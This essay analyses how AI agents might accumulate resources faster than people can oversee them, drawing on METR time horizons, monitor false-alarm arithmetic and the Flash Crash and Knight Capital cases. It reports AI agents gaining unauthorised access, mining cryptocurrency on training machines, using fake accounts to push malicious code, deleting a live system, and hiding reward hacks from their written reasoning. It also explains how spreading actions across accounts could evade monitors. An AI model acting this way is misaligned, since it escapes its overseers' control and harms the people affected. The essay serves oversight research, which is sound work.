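The evidence for compounding growth is strongest for copies of software. The Slammer worm of 2003, a small program that spread by copying itself, grew exponentially before it ran into limits. Fewer machines can run a copy of an AI agent, because a capable model needs much more computing power than a worm, often on specialised chips. Slammer shows how copies can multiply when suitable machines are plentiful, but the doubling time of an AI agent could be very different.

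The number of credentials an agent holds could plausibly follow a similar curve within one organisation. Each account it gets into may contain passwords to several others, so early gains speed up later ones until the agent has searched every account it can reach. This is an inference from how computer systems are connected, and it does not provide a doubling time.

Compute rented through a single account fits neither column of the table well. An agent with the right credential can request 500 machines in one command, and its holdings then jump to the quota and stay there. ROME, the experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency on machines meant for its training, also seems closer to a single step than to a doubling, since it used machines it could already reach. For this kind of resource, the quota affects the number of machines more than the delay does. The delay still determines how long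 the agent can use them and how much the owner has to pay.

Money compounds only if the agent can invest it at a profit. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and had lost money by the end of the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. Those models were from 2025 and newer ones are more capable, but the experiment does not support the assumption that an agent's money doubles.

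Human help probably grows more steadily, since people take time to answer messages and to be persuaded. For most resources, then, the doubling formula is better treated as a worst case than as a forecast. It works as a forecast only for copies and perhaps credentials, and only in the early phase of their growth.

### Fewer human checks per action

Speed also matters without growth, because a faster agent does more between checks if people check it at fixed intervals. With a check every half hour, an agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 60 actions between checks, while one that acts every two seconds takes 900.

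Checking more often soon uses up reviewers' time. Suppose a check takes three minutes and the firm wants one for every 50 actions. An agent that takes 100 actions an hour needs six minutes of a reviewer's time per hour. At 1,000 actions an hour, it needs the full hour, and ten such agents need ten reviewers. The firm will probably check less often or less carefully instead, so that, in Wiener's terms, the reviewers' understanding no longer keeps pace with the machine.

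METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they look fewer things up. A reviewer therefore has fewer actions to check, but each one is larger, and there are fewer natural points to interrupt the work.

Regulators face a similar problem over longer periods. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act assumes systems whose risks stay fairly stable once they are in use, while agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions. In their view, existing arrangements for intermittent oversight do not equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or to intervene when necessary. A regulator that reviews a system once a year may discover a problem too late to correct it.

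Requiring approval before an action gives people time to intervene, but the agent loses its speed advantage for that action. Speed is part of the reason for using an agent, so firms have an incentive to require approval for as few actions as possible.

### What time horizons measure

The time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI progress, shows how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can run without supervision. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 it was about 50 minutes for the leading models, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

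To find an agent's horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to the agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In a simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at half of two-hour tasks and at 80% of half-hour tasks. The agent's own working time does not appear in the formula.

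The newest figures, which METR published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), are much higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. The 3.6-month figure measures how quickly new models improve, so it is unrelated to T in the response-delay formula, which is the time a running agent takes to double its holdings.

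An agent with a short time horizon can also run for a long time. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an agent that rents another server every hour is repeating a short task, and it could go on for weeks if nobody stopped it. Accumulating resources this way therefore takes far less ability than completing a single task that lasts weeks. A long horizon matters when the next step is hard, such as getting around an unfamiliar restriction.

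Longer tasks also make an agent's work harder to check. If an agent finishes overnight a task that would take a person a week, the reviewer the next morning has to understand a week's worth of unfamiliar work before deciding whether to undo any of it.

The measurements are less exact than the headline figures suggest. In an earlier version of the task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Doublings do not all represent the same gain in ability, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI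 time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

A more serious doubt is that the results may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's newest tests included tasks that call for judgement, and none of the evaluations that AI models designed was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, the newest models came closer to the required standard than models from a year earlier.

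Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the charts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while the figure for OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since the 26.7 hours were estimated from scores on another index of AI ability rather than measured on METR's tasks. The rest is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that agents fail or need help much sooner on messy real tasks than on METR's tests.

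How reassuring this is depends on what an agent is trying to get. Building a profitable business or winning people's trust takes judgement and gives slow, unclear feedback, so Naam's figures are probably the better guide for those goals. Starting a server or trying a password gives an immediate, clear result, so it is more like the tasks on which agents have improved fastest.

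## Why is an agent's activity hard to see?

Software routinely starts servers and tries passwords, so an agent that does these things rarely attracts attention. People can miss what an agent is doing in five ways. An act may go unrecorded, nobody may read the record, or somebody may read it and misunderstand it. People may understand each act by itself but never connect it with the agent's other acts. Or somebody may know what is going on and not tell those who could stop it. A firm that fixes one of these problems can still have another. For example, storing more logs does not help if the staff do not read the logs they have.

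### Missing and unread records

Software records only what people set it up to record, and they set up logs for the activity they expect. Visibility also depends on where the agent runs. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked 14 practitioners in cybersecurity, open-source intelligence and related fields how outsiders might detect an AI system beyond human control. An agent on a cloud service leaves traces with the provider, such as bills and network traffic, while one that runs entirely on its owner's machines leaves much less for outsiders to find.

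A missing record triggers no alarm, because alarms respond to log entries, and an empty log can look as if nothing happened. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that flags suspect material. The gap affected the company's defences against chemical and biological misuse by people, not its monitoring of agents, but a gap in agent monitoring could go unnoticed in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure from the same Anthropic document, about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

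In other cases a record exists but nobody looks at it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The test's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but the automated search missed a set of transcripts that included the January one. The evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months when staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR.

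### Ten harmful actions in a million

When harmful actions are rare, software that reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a person can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor catches nine harmful actions but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, one day's alarms take about 834 hours, a full day's work for 104 people.

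A better monitor helps a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which of its two error rates improves.

| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 834 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 834 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Two monitors in a row, each 90% and 1% | 8.1 | 100 | 9 |

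In the last row, a second check removes 99% of the false alarms and loses less than one true case, assuming that the two monitors make their mistakes independently. If both run on similar AI models, they will probably flag the same harmless actions and miss the same harmful ones.

It also helps to rank the alarms by how suspicious each action is. If eight of the nine true cases are among the 500 highest-ranked alarms, people can find those eight in about 42 hours, whereas 500 alarms chosen at random would include less than half a true case on average. Ranking doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. It only determines which alarms go unread, so people would still miss harmful acts that look routine and rank low.

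After finding the January incident, Anthropic ran a search far larger than this example, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagging 9.2 million (1.9%). People would have needed about 380 working years to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each, so Claude read them instead. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the four again is some evidence that the search works, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. A model reviewing transcripts of related models may also share their blind spots.

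### Attention wears out

The 834-hour figure is based on reviewers checking the last alarm of the day as carefully as the first. A reviewer who checks 96 alarms in an eight-hour day will come across a real case about once every 12 working days, and all the other alarms will be harmless.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Bainbridge also cited experiments on vigilance in which even motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source where very little happens.

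Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). An agent's user is often also its supervisor, and has to judge whether each step is safe while getting their own work done. Some developers call this babysitting. The agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, and after enough requests users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Between requests, the agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them.

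Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so an approval given without looking could reward behaviour that the reviewer failed to notice. Their position paper relies on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It is still uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose attention, but there is less doubt that they do, because the effect is consistent with decades of research on automation. Practitioners in Bollinger and colleagues' study also saw that as agents prove useful, their operators review outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

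### Records that people misread

Even an attentive reviewer can misjudge what an agent has done. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or passes the tests in a way nobody intended, the cases supervision is supposed to catch. The agent's report may not correct the mistake, since agents sometimes conceal failures.

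When several agents share a task, much of the record is messages they send each other. Training that rewards only the finished job gives agents no reason to keep those messages readable, and a private shorthand may be more efficient. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, says organisations should plan for failures such as agents' communication drifting beyond human understanding, or agents hiding one message inside another that looks innocent (steganography). In both cases, a firm could keep a complete log and still not know what its agents had agreed to do.

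### Chain of thought as a window

Supervisors of AI agents do have one advantage over supervisors of people, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor can read this chain of thought and may learn, for example, that an agent plans to use a password it found because the permitted route is too slow.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer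 see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

A model under such a penalty can improve its score by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If it only stops writing about them, it keeps the reward they bring. Google's percentages allow a rough estimate, assuming that the features of the solutions track the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there were about 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to about 80. An overseer who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

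The same figures also support reading the model's reasoning. Even after the accidental penalty, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, and an overseer may need only one mention to start an investigation. If each hack had a 36.4% chance of going unmentioned, independently of the others, the chance that five hacks would all go unmentioned is under 1%. Real hacks are probably not independent, since a model that has learned to leave out one type of shortcut may do so every time. A model that needs written steps to solve a hard problem will also struggle to carry out a long, complicated plan without writing some of it down, although it can copy a password without any plan.

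An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is. How weak depends on the model's training and its ability to control what it writes. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Google's accident is not an isolated case. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

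### Acts that look harmless one at a time

An agent might read a settings file, start a server and open a connection to an outside address. A human developer may do each of these on any working day, so a monitor that judges one action at a time will pass all three. The actions look suspicious only when seen together by someone who knows the agent was asked to correct a spelling mistake. The records of these actions are often in different systems run by different teams.

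Harmful activity can consist entirely of normal work. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which a coding agent was, in their view, working as designed. The agent had a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Practitioners interviewed for the study considered an agent's output the best guide to detecting loss of control. An agent might do far more than its task requires, or use great sophistication to pursue a trivial goal. The practitioners had less faith in inhuman working hours or typing speed, which are easy to disguise. Both of the better signs require comparing what an agent did with what someone asked it to do, so a monitor with access only to the agent's actions can't use them. The study's methods remain untested because the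 researchers knew of no confirmed case of loss of control to try them on.

Linking actions to the agents that took them can help more than any improvement in the monitor. Suppose that the million daily actions come from 10,000 agents, with 100 actions each, and that one agent is responsible for all ten harmful ones. With the original monitor, a harmless agent sets off one false alarm a day on average, while the harmful agent sets off about ten alarms. If false alarms are independent, some harmless agent in the company will reach nine in a day only about once in four months. By counting alarms per agent, the company can replace 834 hours of review with a quick look at the agents with the most alarms.

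This works only if the firm can tell which actions belong to the same agent. If the agent spreads its ten harmful actions over ten accounts, each account sets off about two alarms in total, which looks ordinary. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Someone in the developer's position may take such accounts for separate people, and has no obvious way to find out that one agent is behind them or whom to contact about it. Agents do not yet carry a standard identifier that links their actions to an owner.

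### Knowledge that does not reach those who could act

Even when someone correctly understands what an agent is doing, that information may not reach the people who need it. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the most reliable place to detect capable agents is the traffic to the few cloud providers that run the leading models. But the companies that can see this traffic are not the ones currently monitoring for AI safety risks. A provider may notice that a customer's usage has tripled without knowing whether the customer approved the increase, and the customer, who would know, may not check its usage until the bill comes.

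A system can become dangerous even when every component behaves exactly as its designers intended, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) stress in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They use a safety engineering method that looks for the causes of accidents in the connections between parts as well as in the parts themselves. The gaps are wider between organisations, and Reid and colleagues warn of failures between different owners' agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

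Confidentiality can have the same effect, sometimes for good reasons. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to private information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but a government or rival evaluator could not check those conclusions from the published text.

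### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can miss an agent's activity in all the ways a company can, and they also depend on what the company shows them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Part of its argument was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected.

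In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe had indeed been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

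More testing may not settle the matter, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this concern in March in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it as a limitation of its August report. In the fake-accounts case, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute agreed that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but according to XenoSpectrum they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

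In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly qualified conclusion with far more access to private data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing in October becomes weaker as models become more capable. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

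## What happened when trading programs outran their operators?

Financial markets provide some of the best evidence on software that acts faster than people can respond, because exchanges time-stamp every trade and investigators can reconstruct a failure almost second by second. American regulators did this for the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and for Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and cost it more than $460 million.

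### The Flash Crash

The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the main findings of their report.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order would be used up.

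This rule made the program sell faster as trading sped up. Over the previous three days, the market had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in the first 13.5 minutes, or roughly 2,600 a minute.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, added to the volume. They bought some of the contracts at first but soon sold them, often to one another, because they hold few contracts at any one time. Suppose one of them buys 100 contracts and sells them to a second, which sells them to a third. This counts as 300 contracts of trading, although the same 100 contracts changed hands each time. A program that sells 9% of the volume would then sell 27 more contracts instead of nine.

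By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The selling program alone could have used them up in about 24 seconds. At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

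Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its starting price, and most securities were trading at normal prices again.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement reproduced in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs such orders easily. The comparison with the whole day's volume is not very informative, because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, and the effect of the selling at 2:45 depended on how many buyers were left.

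It took investigators nearly five months to explain a crash that had lasted 36 minutes. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, they had to analyse data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best prices on offer for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. They published preliminary findings after 12 days, but a week later they still had not identified the exact causes, according to FIA's *Special Report* (2010). The final report followed at the end of September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Even then there was "no one culprit", according to CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he also blamed bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers that had developed before the large order arrived.

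### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and his co-authors found that the high-frequency traders, whom many people suspected, had traded on 6 May much as they always did. The researchers had a record of every E-mini trade over four days, including the accounts on both sides. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders. These accounts took part in about 29% of the trading on the day of the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

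As the price fell, the relationship between these traders' purchases and price changes stayed much the same as on the three days before, but it changed for the slower middlemen. Shortly before the pause, however, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price fell considerably further. Kirilenko and colleagues caution that prices and holdings influence each other, so their statistics do not establish causes. The evidence suggests that the fast traders did not start the crash but probably made its last seconds worse.

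A program can contribute to a disaster without malfunctioning. The selling program followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders did what had worked on other days. Someone who inspected any one of them on 5 May might have found nothing wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's losses began with a malfunction described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its SMARS program, which ran on eight servers, divided each customer's order into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges.

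SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg could still stop without it.

In July 2012, Knight's engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. They meant it to replace Power Peg, and they reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The installation began on 27 July and took several days. A technician forgot to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

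The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven of the servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

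When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, so somebody had to watch it. It also did not display the account's limit, and under heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

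The account had a $2 million limit, which the positions passed in about one second if they grew at an even pace. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders, so enforcing it depended on a person remembering the figure, noticing the breach and knowing how to stop SMARS.

The technicians then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Undoing the most recent change is often sensible when software fails, but here it left every server running the old code, and new orders set off Power Peg on those seven as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident and had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

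Speed explains the size of the loss, about $10 million per minute of trading, but not why Knight failed to prevent it. The faulty server had been in place for up to five days, and the warning emails arrived almost an hour and a half before the losses began. Only one of the five steps of oversight, the recording, worked. Staff did not read the warnings, could not interpret the positions, had no rule for deciding when to shut the system down, and made the problem worse when they first intervened.

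Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find such weaknesses. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. After the larger failure, it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the regulator's charges (SEC, 2013).

### Crashes too short for anyone to see

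In both cases people had at least a few minutes to act. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for much faster events. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520 of these small crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

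The researchers noticed that the events changed character at about the speed of human reactions. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, the mathematical pattern that price changes usually follow over longer periods. The pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events. They interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase", in which programs alone determine prices.

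To explain why such a phase would be unstable, they used a model in which N traders choose among strategies based on the last m movements of the price. The model has 2^(m+1) substantially different strategies, so what matters is the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) / N

With 1,000 traders and m = 10, there are 2,048 strategies and few traders share one. With m = 4 there are only 32, so about 31 traders share each strategy on average and tend to buy or sell together. When the market is crowded (η below 1), typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, so four times as many traders would mean swings four times as large. In an uncrowded market, swings grow roughly with the square root of the number of traders, so they would only about double. Johnson and his co-authors argue that programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple and use little past information, which means a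 small m and a crowded market.

Johnson and colleagues had data on prices but not on the identities of the traders, so they could only infer the shift to an all-machine phase from the timing and the model. They invited other explanations.

In 2012, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon offered an explanation for sudden falls in share prices, based on market rules and types of order. American shares trade on many exchanges at once, and the rules protect only the best price on each. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader sell a large amount on one exchange immediately, as long as the trader also sends orders to meet the best prices elsewhere. Suppose the highest bid on each of two exchanges is $10.00 for 100 shares, and the next bid is $9.80 on the first and $9.99 on the second. A trader in a hurry can sell to both bidders at $10.00 and then sell on the first exchange at $9.80. The price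 there falls by 2% although buyers at $9.99 are still waiting on the second. On this account, the fault lies largely in how the market is organised, whether or not machines crowd into the same strategy.

A newer study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), emphasizes brief shortages of buyers or sellers as an explanation for these events. It applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 2021 and compared the results with earlier work on 2007 and 2008. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events occurred on a single day in January, mostly in American Airlines shares, when many investors who had bet against certain shares were forced to buy them.

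The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest price jumps tended to come with small amounts of trading. Both findings suggest traders had withdrawn their orders, so even a modest trade could move the price a long way. Most events also happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when there are fewer orders. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that this mechanism does not depend on whether the traders are people or programs, because both can cancel orders, but the researchers do not exclude other mechanisms.

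A few prices recovered after a single trade, but most stayed at first at the extreme they had reached. Within the next 50 to 100 trades, it was usually clear whether a price would recover almost fully or only in part.

The similar patterns across the years are some evidence against the theory of an all-machine phase, since algorithms traded 92% of American share volume by 2019. They do not refute it, because programs were already common in 2007. The competing explanations differ mainly in what they imply about preventing such events. Under all of them, a person has no time to intervene in an event that lasts less than a second, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

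### Why circuit breakers work in markets

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. The breaker in the E-mini market was designed for stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a level an investor has chosen. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and trigger another. If the exchange's software calculated that a chain of these orders would move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent, it paused trading. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

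Five seconds is too short for people to work out what is going on, but long enough for programs, and some people, to place new buy orders. A single recovery doesn't prove that the pause turned the market round, since the price might have been about to rise anyway. CME still relies on such pauses. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reports that CME used several ten-second pauses during a sharp fall in December 2018 and credited them with preventing a worse fall.

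The pause could take effect at once because all E-mini trading passes through a single exchange, whereas shares trade on several. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in three large companies, but orders moved to other venues that did not follow the same rule. Shares in one of the companies, the consulting firm Accenture, changed hands for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had started to recover. Regulators and the major exchanges then agreed on a common rule. According to PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, a trial that began in 2010 halted trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

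Everyone who trades on an exchange has accepted its power to halt trading, so the exchange doesn't have to persuade anyone before using it. It also doesn't have to understand the cause of the problem. Its software stopped the E-mini market when a threshold was reached, months before investigators could explain why the market had reached it. A false alarm does little harm, since traders lose only a few seconds or minutes.

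Exchanges can also reverse some of the harm. PLANADVISER reports that they cancelled nearly 21,000 trades in the weeks after the Flash Crash. They can do this because they know both parties, and a trade is largely a change in records of who owns what. But the remedy is rough. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the normal price, so an investor who had sold at 55% below it had to bear the loss.

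These protections did not save Knight. Of the 154 stocks it traded, the SEC counted 37 in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made up more than half the trading. A breaker triggered by price would therefore probably not have stopped most of its trading. Market-wide breakers protect prices, and Knight's counterparties had done nothing wrong. Protecting the firm required a check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had come in, which Knight did not have.

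### How far do the cases apply to AI agents?

Neither case supports the premise that agents benefit from having resources. The $6.65 billion of share positions were a by-product of a missing counter and were of no use to Knight's router. They did not help it acquire more, so its holdings grew roughly steadily instead of doubling, as they would in the worst case of the response-delay formula. People met no resistance once they found the right switch.

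The cases are much better evidence for the premises about speed, visibility and late intervention. They show that a program can build up enormous holdings before competent people stop it, even when they have warnings, a strong financial motive to stop it and full legal authority over it. An AI agent with the same permissions could do the same by mistake. If the agent also had a reason to acquire those holdings, the human failures at Knight would be no easier to avoid.

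AI agents act more slowly than Knight's router did, and in that respect they are easier to stop. The router made about 1,500 trades a second, while an agent that takes one action every two seconds is 3,000 times slower. Many copies working in parallel would narrow this gap, and so would an agent that writes and starts a fast program of its own. But for most of the work that agents do now, people have minutes or hours to intervene, while Knight's staff had seconds.

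Circuit breakers are harder to apply to AI agents. A cloud provider can act somewhat like an exchange by freezing an account when the number of machines passes a limit. But an agent with accounts at two providers could shift its work to the other, much as orders for Accenture shares went elsewhere when one exchange slowed down. Those orders followed routing rules that people had written, whereas an agent may find an alternative that nobody planned for. There is also no single number, like a price, that reveals trouble across all of an agent's activities.

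The remedy of cancelling trades applies only partly to AI agents. A provider can shut down machines and a firm can replace a stolen password, but nobody can take back data that an agent has copied to a computer outside their control. A halt is useful against such actions only if it happens before them.

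## What do computer worms and pricing programs show?

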